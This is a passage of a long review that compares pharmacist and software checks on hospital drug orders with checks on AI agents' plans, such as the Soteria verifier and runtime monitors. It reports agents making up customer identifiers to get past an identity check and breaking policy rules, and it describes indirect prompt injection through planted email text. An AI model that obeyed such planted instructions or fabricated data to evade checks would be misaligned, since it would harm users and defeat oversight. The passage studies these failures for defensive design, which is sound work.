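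Three events are too few to show that the computer made such errors more common. The pharmacist checked more than twice as many computer orders as paper ones, so even if the risk per order were the same, all three would fall in the computer group about a third of the time. The two people who graded the errors also knew which system had produced each one. A doctor could order daily vancomycin just as easily on paper. The unit menu and the activation step are better evidence of a new hazard, because the software itself created the opportunity for those mistakes.

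Koppel (2005), in *What do we know about medication errors made via a CPOE system*, pointed out that within the London totals, missing doses, units and frequencies became much rarer, while wrong doses became almost twice as common. He also questioned whether the system lacked decision support, because a menu of doses influences what a doctor orders even if its designers meant it only as a convenience.

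Incident reports suggest that order entry could prevent more medication errors than it contributes to. Amato and colleagues (2017), in *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, analysed 2,522 reports of medication errors. Of those related to order entry, the software had contributed to 13.1%, and order entry might have prevented the other 86.9%. But staff report only a small, unrepresentative share of errors, as the wrong-patient counts show.

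A system can also fail by accepting an order it should have stopped. Schiff, Amato, Eguale and colleagues (2015), in *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors*, reviewed about 10,000 error reports, picked out recurring mistakes, and had testers try to enter them on 13 systems at 16 sites. The testers succeeded with about 80% of the orders. They entered 28% easily and another 28% with only minor workarounds and no warning. When a warning appeared, they could usually override it. These results show that hospitals were still using systems open to mistakes that other hospitals had already reported. However, the testers were trying to get the orders through, so 80% is not the share of everyday errors that get past the software.

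### The deaths in Pittsburgh

The most serious charge against order entry is that it increased deaths among children transferred from other hospitals to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han et al., 2005) compared the 13 months before the hospital introduced order entry with the 5 months after. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%), and afterwards 36 of 548 died (6.6%). After adjustment for other differences between the children, the odds of death were about three times as high as before.

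Later studies at other children's hospitals did not find a rise in mortality. Mortality at a Seattle intensive care unit was 4.2% in the 13 months before it installed the same company's system and 3.5% in the 13 months after, a difference that could be due to chance (Del Beccaro and colleagues, 2006). Longhurst and colleagues (2010) reported a 20% fall in mortality across a children's hospital at Stanford. All three studies compared mortality before and after installation, so other changes may explain the results. The Pittsburgh study also covered a particularly fragile group of children, and only the first months of use, when staff were still learning the system.

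The rollouts differed in ways that could matter. Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital in six days. Doctors there had been able to write orders while a sick child was still on the way, but the new system accepted orders only after the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order also took longer than writing one. At about the same time as the switch, the hospital moved its drugs to a central pharmacy. Pittsburgh had no ready-made groups of orders for intensive care, whereas Seattle had prepared them in advance.

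*Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department* (Atey, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) attributes a rise in deaths at a hospital with a new ordering system to a false sense of security. If the hospital is the one in Pittsburgh, delay is a better explanation, and the doctors there emphasised it. A correct order that arrives too late can harm a child. The evidence suggests that a badly planned introduction of order entry can be dangerous, but it does not show that order entry in general increases deaths.

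### Why a tidy record can hide the error

A pharmacist who receives an order for "methotrexate, once daily" cannot tell whether the doctor chose that frequency, accepted a default or had another patient in mind. The pharmacy's label and the nurse's chart will not show which happened, because both will match the order.

The record may also fail to show that someone corrected an order. Cho, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, observed nurses in two Korean intensive care units where doctors had used order entry for years. The study covered ten groups of drugs, most of them high-risk. Of 534 orders, 286 had at least one error. Nearly all the errors were omissions, most often of the route of administration, which the software evidently did not require. The study did not compare order entry with paper orders, so it does not show that order entry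 caused the omissions.

Nurses usually filled the gaps by following the units' written protocol, and the researchers counted 94% of the errors as intercepted. That figure is somewhat generous, because in ten cases following the protocol led to an error in giving the drug. When nurses gave a drug correctly despite a faulty order, they charted it as the doctor had ordered it 60% of the time and as they had given it only 28% of the time. Anyone who later read a chart that matched the faulty order would see no sign that a nurse had corrected it, so the hospital would have little reason to fix the ordering screen.

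In these units, doctors gave some orders aloud and entered them later. If a doctor entered one of these orders incorrectly, the nurse who had followed the spoken instruction appeared to have given the wrong drug or used the wrong route. Spoken orders accounted for 37 of the 58 apparent administration errors. Comparing the order with the action was misleading here because the doctor had entered the order after the nurse acted.

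### Recording the reason for the drug

One remedy is to have the doctor enter the indication, the condition the drug is meant to treat. A pharmacist or a program can then compare it with the rest of the order. An order for daily methotrexate could be correct, because some cancer treatments involve doses on consecutive days, but if the indication is rheumatoid arthritis, the daily schedule is an error. The indication can also expose an order entered for the wrong patient, if that patient does not have the condition.

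The evidence for prompts that ask for an indication is limited. Galanter and colleagues (2013) studied a hospital where an alert appeared if a doctor ordered certain drugs for a patient who had no listed condition that would explain them. Over six years, 127,320 alerts led doctors to catch 32 wrong-patient orders, about one for every 4,000 alerts. The study had no control group, did not measure injuries, and does not show whether an indication helps anyone notice a wrong dose or frequency.

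Most of those alerts presumably appeared because the list of conditions was incomplete, and doctors who see thousands of such alerts may start choosing any reason that closes the window. The indication has to come from the doctor's knowledge of the patient, because one that the software fills in from the drug's most common use would match the drug even if the doctor had picked the wrong drug. The traveller could likewise tell the agent that he is cancelling because he accidentally booked the same flight twice. If the plan showed that reason beside a booking with a chosen seat and a connecting flight, a checker would have grounds to ask whether it was the right booking to cancel.

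## What does a pharmacist's check catch, and what does it let through?

When a doctor signs an order on a computer, the order joins a queue in the hospital pharmacy. A pharmacist compares it with the patient's record and often approves it within seconds. Pharmacists stop many wrong doses and duplicate drugs this way. Researchers know much less about what pharmacists miss, because most studies count only the errors that someone noticed.

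### What the pharmacist sees and can do

The check takes a few clicks on screen. According to Northern Light Health's *Verify Orders* (2023), a guide for pharmacists at a group of American hospitals, the pharmacist selects a patient, opens that patient's orders, marks one as verified and applies the change. Another button verifies all the patient's orders at once.

Before approving an order, the pharmacist is supposed to compare it with the hospital's information about the patient. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, which covers hospitals in the United States and Finland, lists the items to check as the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other drugs, and the order's dose, route, frequency and duration. Decision-support software alerts the pharmacist to some problems. But *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication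 order review system* (Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) notes that no standard specifies everything a review must include. Each pharmacist therefore decides how closely to look.

If the order seems right, the pharmacist verifies it and the pharmacy can dispense the drug. Otherwise, the pharmacist can reject the order, change it where hospital rules allow, or ask the doctor to change it.

That list of things to compare doesn't include the reason for prescribing the drug, and the order may not give it either. To judge the order for daily methotrexate, the pharmacist may have to look for rheumatoid arthritis among the patient's diagnoses or call the doctor.

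The record can also be out of date or incomplete. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* (Qin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes software at a hospital in Chengdu, China, that kept the diagnosis from a patient's admission even after it no longer applied. If a patient arrived with bleeding in the gut, the software still treated anti-inflammatory painkillers as dangerous after the bleeding had stopped. In *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Time to Order Resolution* (2018), Watkins, Aguero and Jaecks found that 29% of the antibiotic orders they examined at a Philadelphia hospital lacked details of the patient's allergy. The median time to settle an order was 21 minutes shorter when the details were there.

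Talking with staff can give a pharmacist information that the record leaves out. For *A prospective, multicenter study of pharmacist activities resulting in medication error interception* (2012), pharmacists in four American emergency departments logged 364 errors they intercepted over a total of 1,000 hours. They caught 187 while advising other staff and 127 while reviewing orders. They may have spent more time advising than reviewing, so these counts do not show which is the better check. But a third of the errors involved spoken orders, which a pharmacist who only reviewed a queue of orders would have caught later, if at all.

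### Errors that pharmacists intercept

Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues (2021) recorded 7,187 errors that pharmacists caught at 11 American hospitals over six weeks in early 2019. They counted an error if a pharmacist questioned an order during verification and the doctor agreed to change it. Reviewers at each hospital judged that 3,349 of these errors could have had serious consequences and that another 175 could have been life-threatening.

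In one case, a patient's long-acting insulin should have been reduced from 18 units to 16, but the new order was for 16 units per kilogram, a total of 984 units. A pharmacist can recognise that dose as an error without knowing the doctor's plans. In another case, a doctor ordered the anticoagulant heparin for a 95-year-old woman who took warfarin at home and had come to hospital with rectal bleeding. The heparin order looked normal on its own, so the pharmacist needed the patient's history to see the danger.

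The table shows 11 of the 14 types of error in the study.

| Type of error | Errors intercepted | Share judged serious or life-threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, rate or frequency | 2,298 | 47% |
| Duplicate treatment | 1,431 | 35% |
| Wrong timing | 960 | 60% |
| Wrong route or dosage form | 482 | 24% |
| Wrong drug | 428 | 47% |
| Incomplete order | 278 | 28% |
| Conflict with the patient's disease | 275 | 79% |
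| Conflict with a laboratory result | 165 | 72% |
| Interaction with another drug | 162 | 78% |
| Allergy | 87 | 83% |
| Wrong patient | 48 | 54% |

Conflicts with a disease, a laboratory result, another drug or an allergy made up less than a tenth of the interceptions, but reviewers judged 78% of these conflicts serious or worse. They gave that rating to only 28% of incomplete orders, which a required field could have prevented. Bobb's team in Chicago had similarly predicted that order entry would work best against the less dangerous errors. A pharmacist with access to the patient's record can catch some of the errors that order entry doesn't prevent.

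Pharmacists intercepted only 48 orders for the wrong patient. Doctors may correct most wrong-patient orders before a pharmacist opens them, as they did in Adelman's studies. Pharmacists may also seldom recognise them, since an ordinary dose of a common drug looks plausible for almost anyone.

The hospitals' rates ranged from 4 to 87 interceptions per 1,000 patient-days, with a median of 39. Recording was voluntary, and much of this variation probably comes from how diligently pharmacists did it. One hospital recorded 38 errors in six weeks and rated 82% of them serious or life-threatening. Another recorded 2,108 and rated 37% that way. Pharmacists at the first hospital may have recorded only the errors that seemed important enough to write down.

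Most intercepted errors would not have injured anyone. To estimate the money saved, Cabri and colleagues assumed that 2.6% of the serious and life-threatening errors would have caused an injury if the pharmacist had not intervened. On that assumption, the 7,187 interceptions prevented about 92 injuries. The true number could be quite different, because the team got 2.6% by cautiously halving a figure from hospitals' own records of pharmacists' interventions.

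The 11 hospitals did not count the errors that pharmacists missed. Wang, Herzog and colleagues looked for both caught and missed errors in *Prevention of Pediatric Medication Errors by Hospital Pharmacists* (2007). They followed 16,938 orders on the children's units of a large hospital by reading the records every day, asking staff about errors and collecting voluntary reports. They found 865 errors. Pharmacists caught 78% of the prescribing errors that could have harmed a child.

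However, nobody intercepted any of the potentially harmful errors in giving the drugs, which caused half of the preventable injuries. These errors happen after the pharmacist's check, so even a perfect review of every order would not have caught them.

The 78% in Wang's study is much higher than the roughly 6% of ordering errors that pharmacists caught in the two Boston hospitals Leape's team studied. Wang's pharmacists specialised in treating children and kept monitoring the drugs after approving the orders, which may explain part of the difference. A pharmacist who only reviews orders in a queue might catch fewer errors.

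### Errors that get past the pharmacist

The pharmacists in Wang's study missed 22% of the potentially harmful prescribing errors. The researchers judged that computerized order entry could have caught between 54% and 73% of the harmful prescribing and transcription errors that remained. Software and pharmacists therefore seem to miss different errors, which is a reason to use both.

Pharmacists can miss very large errors too. In *Tenfold medication errors*, Doherty and Donnell (2012) found more than 250 doses that were wrong by a factor of ten at a children's hospital over five years. Pharmacists caught nearly half of them. Nurses may have caught some of the rest, and others may have arisen after the pharmacist's check.

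How pharmacists organise their work also affects how much they find. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a centre in China that prepares intravenous drugs, where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved. Pharmacists in the control group found fault with 0.24% of 39,798 prescriptions. Those working in a new, "pharmacist-oriented" way found fault with 1% of 39,810, and they identified 45 wrong frequencies, compared with 2 in the control group. If the two sets of prescriptions contained about as many errors, the control group missed roughly three quarters of the errors that the new way of working would have caught.

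**Reported errors in Houston.** *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* gives a far more reassuring figure of 4.87 reported errors per 100,000 orders. From July 2011 to June 2012, 50 pharmacists at a large Houston hospital verified 1,887,751 orders, and the hospital's voluntary reporting system contained 92 errors by them. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the process was "remarkably safe".

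That conclusion holds only if staff reported most of the errors, which is unlikely. Wang's study found preventable injuries in 0.09% of orders, or 90 per 100,000. Half of these arose when nurses gave the drugs. The remaining injuries, about 45 per 100,000, are still roughly nine times the Houston rate for all errors, including harmless ones. The patients were different, and pharmacists could not have prevented all of those injuries. But much of the gap probably exists because Wang's team searched for errors, while the Houston hospital relied on staff to report them.

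A voluntary report requires someone to notice the error, trace it to the pharmacist's check and take the time to write it up. A pharmacist who approves a wrong dose usually believes it is right, so he has nothing to report. If the patient then gets worse, the staff may blame the disease. Pneumococcal vaccine was the product most often involved in the Houston errors. Those errors were duplicate orders, which are easy to see afterwards in the patient's record. Pharmacists may not report even the errors they notice, as may have happened with the contradictory prescriptions at the Houston veterans' hospital.

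The Houston reports are more useful for comparing shifts, if staff were about as likely to report errors on busy days as on quiet ones. Reported errors rose with workload, from 2.58 per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified between 100 and 200 orders to 8.44 when they verified 201 to 400 and 11.11 when they verified more than 400.

These are rates per shift, and a pharmacist who checks twice as many orders has twice as many chances to miss something. Between the first two groups, errors more than tripled while the number of orders roughly doubled, so the risk per order may also have risen. Between the second group and the third, errors rose by only about a third, which the extra orders alone could explain. If busy pharmacists also file fewer reports, the true effect of workload is larger than it appears here.

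In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey in Nebraska, a third of pharmacists said they had been involved in at least one error in the past six months. They attributed most of the problems to workloads that made them rush.

Ojha and colleagues estimated how long pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals took to review orders for ten common drugs. They counted the time from the pharmacist's previous approval, or from when he opened the queue, until he approved the order. The median was 10 seconds, and a quarter of the reviews took 4 seconds or less. A pharmacist can't compare an order with a patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs in 4 seconds unless he already knows the patient or relies on software for the comparison.

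There is little evidence that pharmacists spend longer on complicated orders. Earlier research that the Mayo team drew on found that pharmacists spent an average of 8 seconds on low-complexity orders, 24 on moderate ones and 19 on the most complex. Each group had only 30 orders and the times varied widely, so the main analysis could not rule out chance. The classification may also have been poor, since the drugs that researchers considered complex were not necessarily the ones that pharmacists had to think about.

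### How often staff override alerts

Prescribers override most of the software's alerts, going ahead with the order despite the warning, so the alerts can't be relied on to make up for a hurried review. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

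Many of these decisions were correct because the alerts were unnecessary. Reviewers who examined the patients' charts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The second range is so wide that it mainly reflects differences in the alerts and the reviewers' criteria. An inappropriate override may let a real error through, and all five studies that also looked at injuries associated inappropriate overrides with more of them.

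These two problems are related. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding unnecessary alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also click past a warning that could have prevented harm.

Staff at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, tested their medication alert software before introducing it. They switched off 12 of its 19 types of check and set three others to appear only on request, but the software still produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), two pharmacists examined 647 of these alerts, including all the severe ones and all those for duplicate drugs. They judged that 535 were factually correct but only 105 mattered for the patient concerned.

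For example, the software correctly warned that the blood-pressure drug candesartan and the diuretic spironolactone can raise potassium to a dangerous level when taken together. The pharmacists considered this warning irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. Software that checked the latest potassium result first could hold back many such alerts. Before showing an allergy alert, it could look for evidence that the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction.

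The pharmacists in Erlangen also made 244 interventions, 158 of which had no corresponding alert. Some of the 158 might have set off an alert if the hospital had left all the checks on. The pharmacists also joined the doctors' ward rounds once a week and reviewed each patient's treatment as a whole, so they had more information than a pharmacist who works through a queue.

**Making alerts harder to ignore.** *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai whose software used three levels of alert. The software flagged 123,914 outpatient prescriptions in a year.

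| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or give a reason for keeping it | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The 97% is mostly due to the software not letting the doctor continue, and does not show that the alerts were right. The hospital also used different alert levels for different problems, so the table does not show what would happen if the hospital turned a reminder into a warning. Alerts about the reason for the drug were mostly reminders, and doctors issued 98% of those prescriptions anyway. Recording the reason for a drug will achieve little if doctors can ignore the resulting alerts.

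Pharmacists had a small part in this system. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription after a warning, the software sent it to a pharmacist if one was online, and issued it if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists received 1,384 prescriptions in the year and did not respond in time to 295. They approved 868 of the others and objected to 220. Doctors rejected 60 of the objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. The records would show that all 1,384 prescriptions had gone to a pharmacist, although pharmacists made no decision in time on about a fifth of them.

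The software also missed one error thousands of times because two programs read the same number differently. Doctors prescribed a steroid nasal spray on a form with a default dose of 2, meaning two sprays in each nostril. The checking program took the 2 as the total for both nostrils. That total is correct for children aged 3 to 11, so no alert appeared, but the children were due to receive four sprays, twice the recommended dose. Before pharmacists worked out the problem and changed the rule in April 2024, the program flagged two to four wrong doses of this drug a month. In May it flagged 3,022.

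An agent's plan and the tool that carries it out could be mismatched in a similar way. A plan might set a price limit per ticket that a runtime monitor applies to the whole booking. The monitor would be checking the right field with the wrong definition, so more careful checking by the same program would not help.

Qin and colleagues describe a new system at a hospital in Chengdu that checks medication orders against about 90,000 rules, which staff had adapted to their own hospital. Because wrong routes and frequencies were mostly oversights, the system didn't send the riskier ones to a pharmacist but blocked them until the doctor corrected them. The share of flagged orders that doctors changed rose from 8.6% in 2022 to 31.9% in 2024, after the hospital introduced the system.

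This large apparent improvement came as the number of flagged orders fell from about 547,000 to about 80,000, and the number that doctors changed fell from about 47,000 to about 25,000. Doctors may have made fewer mistakes, since the hospital had also trained them and begun to penalise departments for unreasonable orders. The new rules may also have stopped flagging acceptable orders, or some with real errors. The study did not measure injuries, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered most.

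### Letting some orders skip the pharmacist

If most reviews are brief and most orders are fine, pharmacists might do more good by focusing on the risky ones. A hospital could then use auto-verification, where software checks an order against certain rules and, if it meets them, releases it without a pharmacist's review. American hospitals have limited freedom to do this. The Joint Commission accredits many of them, and its guidance, *Medication Dispensing*, rejects any blanket policy of auto-verifying selected drugs. It requires a pharmacist to review all orders, with a few exceptions, such as when a patient urgently needs the drug and waiting could cause harm.

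Emergency departments use these exceptions. In *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders*, Todd, Thompson and Russell (2020) examined a year of orders in a children's emergency department, where about 32,000 of 46,000 orders bypassed the pharmacist through auto-verification. The researchers searched these for doses more than 20% outside the standard range for the child's age or weight, then read the charts. They considered fewer than 1% of the orders potentially erroneous and found no identifiable harm from any of them.

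This suggests that gross dose errors were uncommon, but it is weak evidence that skipping the review was safe. A search that starts from doses will miss most interactions, allergies and wrong drugs. One per cent of 32,000 orders is 320, so there could have been almost one error a day. Even finding no injuries among 300 errors would be compatible with a true rate of one injury per hundred errors. Todd and colleagues also had no comparison group, so the study does not show how many of these errors a pharmacist would have caught, or how many children would have waited longer for a drug they needed.

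In the Mayo Clinic study, Ojha and colleagues compared rules with pharmacists on the same orders. They wrote rules for ten common drugs, covering dose, allergies, laboratory results, interactions and similar matters, and ran them in the background for five days. The pharmacists reviewed every order as usual, without seeing the rules' results.

| | Rules would have released the order | Rules would have sent it to a pharmacist |
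|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved the order as written | 7,388 | 5,745 |
| Order changed, rejected or cancelled | 105 | 166 |

The rules would have released more than half of the 13,133 orders that pharmacists approved, saving pharmacists across the Mayo hospitals an estimated 29 hours a week. But they would also have released 105 of the 271 orders that needed to be changed or cancelled. The rules were only moderately good at finding these orders, which made up 1.4% of the orders they would have released and 2.8% of those they would have held back.

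The researchers found no significant safety concerns in the 105 cases, although in two of them the rules had not detected that a heart-rhythm result was still unconfirmed. In 51 cases, someone changed the schedule, for example so that a patient took a stomach-acid drug before meals. In 19, there were two identical orders, and the rules kept one while the pharmacist kept the other.

The larger uncertainty concerns the 7,388 orders that both the rules and the pharmacists approved. The study treated the pharmacist's decision as correct, and nobody checked these orders again. If the rules and a pharmacist's 4-second review both missed an error, the study counted that as a success. The result supports the narrower conclusion that, for these drugs, replacing the pharmacist with the rules would have lost few important corrections that pharmacists were making.

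The balance between safety and time saved also varied by drug. For potassium chloride, the rules held back 30 of the 31 orders that were later changed or cancelled, but also 1,315 of the 1,860 that pharmacists approved. For pantoprazole, the stomach-acid drug, they released more than half of the approved orders and about half of those that needed a change. Strict rules make sense for potassium chloride because a mistake can kill, even though they save pharmacists relatively little time.

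A developer could sort an agent's plans in the same way and send only some to a person. The Mayo rules worked as well as they did because the hospital's computer already held the facts they needed, such as the patient's age and laboratory results. But the software could not use a rule to determine which of his two bookings the traveller wanted to keep, so it would have to send him every irreversible cancellation, including the many that the agent had got right.

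## How can an agent's plan be recorded and checked before it acts?

An agent's plan can go through much the same steps as a drug order. The agent writes the plan in a fixed format, and software checks it against rules before the agent acts. Researchers have tested this on simulated airline and shop tasks. It stops agents from breaking the written rules, but it is much less effective at catching a plan that follows every rule but cancels the wrong booking.

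### Deciding step by step or planning first

A basic agent chooses each tool call after reading the result of the last one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this design with plan-then-execute, in which one language model, the planner, turns the request into a full list of steps. A separate component, the executor, then carries them out. The executor can be a smaller model or ordinary code that calls the tool named in each step. Some designs add a verifier, a person or program that inspects the plan before the executor starts. If the verifier is a program, it should use a different model or prompt from the planner, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

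Planning first makes the agent harder to hijack. A language model receives web pages and emails as text, just as it receives its user's instructions, and it can confuse the two. An attacker can plant an instruction in a page the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Suppose the traveller's agent searches his email for the two bookings and opens a message containing an instruction to forward his other emails to a stranger. A step-by-step agent chooses its next action after reading that message, so it might forward the emails. If the planner had already fixed the steps as "find both bookings, then cancel the duplicate", the executor would have no forwarding step to carry out.

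Planted text can still change the data that a planned step uses. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, an agent plans to find a company report online and email a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't add a step, but the attacker's text may reach the chief executive in the summary. A fake confirmation email could also supply the wrong booking number, and the traveller's agent would cancel the wrong flight while still following its plan. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend further defences, such as giving the executor access only to the tool it needs for the current step, and having a separate model read untrusted material and pass on only specific facts in a fixed format.

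A fixed plan is also less flexible. If the airline's website returns an error, a step-by-step agent can try something else, while a simple plan-then-execute agent is left with a plan that no longer works. Developers can let the planner write a new plan after a failure, but if the planner uses text that an outsider wrote, the agent loses some of its protection.

The same conflict affects how specific a plan can be, because an agent that looks up the booking numbers before it plans has already read outside material. One compromise is to write the plan early, with blanks for facts the agent will look up and branches for what it might find. A program can then check every branch before the agent knows any of the numbers.

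### How Soteria checks a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking plans that contain blanks and branches. It checks single calls against tool contracts and sequences of calls against policy rules.

A tool contract states what must be true of the inputs before a call (the precondition) and what the tool guarantees about the result (the postcondition). For a payment tool, the contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

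A policy rule describes which calls must come before or after others. For example, the simulated airline's policy says that the agent must confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. In simplified notation, the rule is:

> ∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. (c′ ≺ c) ∧ (c′.booking = c.booking) ∧ (c′.result = true)

Under this rule, every cancellation c must come after a check c′ on the same booking that confirmed no flight was flown. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the booking, so that the agent can't make up a figure.

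The plan is a set of states joined by transitions. Each state is a stage of the task, and in each transition the agent makes at most one tool call and moves to the next state. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the agent may take that transition. The plan ends when the agent has finished the task or can't safely continue.

He and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. In this simplified case, the airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The planner writes this plan:

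1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer made it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.
4. Cancel the reservation.

Before the agent makes any call, Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program that proves statements about code. Dafny keeps track of everything known at each state s, written Σ(s), such as the facts that the lookup guarantees. It then makes three checks:

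- **Tool contracts.** Every call must meet its precondition, however the agent reached that point. If g is the guard on the call, Σ(s) and g together must imply the precondition.
- **Progress.** The plan must have no dead branches, so every state before the end must be reachable. Wherever the plan branches, Σ(s) must also imply that at least one guard is true, so that the agent can't get stuck. Step 3 passes because every booking is either more than 24 hours old or not.
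- **Policy.** Every possible path through the plan must obey every policy rule.

The plan fails the policy check because the path ending in step 4 never checks whether the customer has already flown. Without Soteria, the mistake could have gone through, since the airline's cancellation tool doesn't enforce the policy. Soteria reports which rule failed, and the planner adds the missing check. The plan must also stop if the customer has flown; otherwise, one path would still cancel a partly used booking.

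The planner can retry up to eight times. If the plan still fails the checks, Soteria uses the best partly verified version and warns the executor about the rules it could not confirm. To help plans pass, the planner assembles them from ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. In a test on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed all the checks with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

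A runtime monitor then checks each call against the same contracts and rules just before it runs, because the executor is also a language model and may not follow the plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the executor receives the reason and the plan's remaining steps.

In Soteria's guided mode, the executor may make any call that breaks no rule, even if it isn't in the plan. Strict mode allows only the calls that the plan permits at that point. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode may block the harmless lookup. But guided mode also allows harmful calls that no rule forbids, so a planted instruction could still redirect the agent. He et al. ran their main experiments in guided mode and did not test such attacks.

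### What the plan adds to the monitor

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. In 50 airline service tasks and 114 online shop tasks, a language model played the customer. The other 43 tasks, from a benchmark called Toolathlon, involved files, documents and command lines. They compared Soteria with an agent that had the policy only in its instructions and with three systems that check each call at runtime.

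With Soteria, no agent broke a rule in any task. With the alternatives, every model broke a rule in at least 7% of tasks on every benchmark, counting both finished and unfinished tasks. A task counted as a success if the agent did what the customer wanted and broke no rule. Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The last column of the table shows how many tasks agents completed with the alternatives, regardless of violations.

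| Benchmark | Model | Soteria: success | Best alternative: success | Best alternative: completed, with or without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 58.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-mini | 35.1% | 20.2% | 28.1% |
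| Shop | Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Shop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1% | 31.6% | 38.6% |
| Shop | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 4.7% | 20.9% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.6% | 11.6% | 30.2% |

The researchers counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the perfect record shows only that the monitor works as intended, not that the rules are the right ones.

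Much of the gain in success also comes from counting a task as failed if the agent broke a rule. On the Toolathlon tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without checks and 18.6% with Soteria, but it broke a rule in most of the tasks it completed without checks. Many of these rules were precautions, such as reading a file back after writing it. An agent that wrote the right file but skipped this step was counted as failing the task.

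These violations are closer to medication errors than to injuries, because some do no harm. Skipping the check for flown flights, for example, is harmless if the customer hasn't flown. In the hospital studies, order entry reduced harmless errors more clearly than injuries. The same could be true of these violations, but the study did not count the harmful ones separately.

To see which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row of this table comes from their main experiment.

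| | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan and no checks | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Plan, not verified | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With runtime monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan added one successful task out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini and none with Gemini. The monitor, which the researchers added last, made the largest difference. With Gemini, the agent completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, but with it the agent broke no rules. Nearly all the plans with sub-plans passed verification, so most of the violations that remained before the researchers added the monitor probably came from executors that did not follow their plans.

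He and colleagues did not test their monitor without a plan, so it is hard to tell how much the plan adds. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, an earlier runtime monitor that they tested using a translation of their rules. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria succeeded in 60% of tasks and AgentSpec in 50%. When they repeated this comparison five times, the averages were 50.8% and 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria's planner had only three retries in the repeated runs, which may have lowered its score.

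The shop tasks give stronger evidence for the plan. Soteria had a higher success rate than the unchecked agent with all four models, while AgentSpec's was slightly lower with three and 9 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6. The plan helped most clearly by getting the agent to finish the job. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human, and it made the expected kind of change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With Soteria's plan, which specified the call to make, it did so in all of them.

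This may still matter for safety, because an agent that the monitor blocks has to do something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents. In one, also on customer service tasks, software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents found other unsafe routes, such as making up customer identifiers to get past an identity check. A plan that offers a permitted alternative may reduce this problem, which would fit the shop results. However, the evidence is limited. The review gave its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies.

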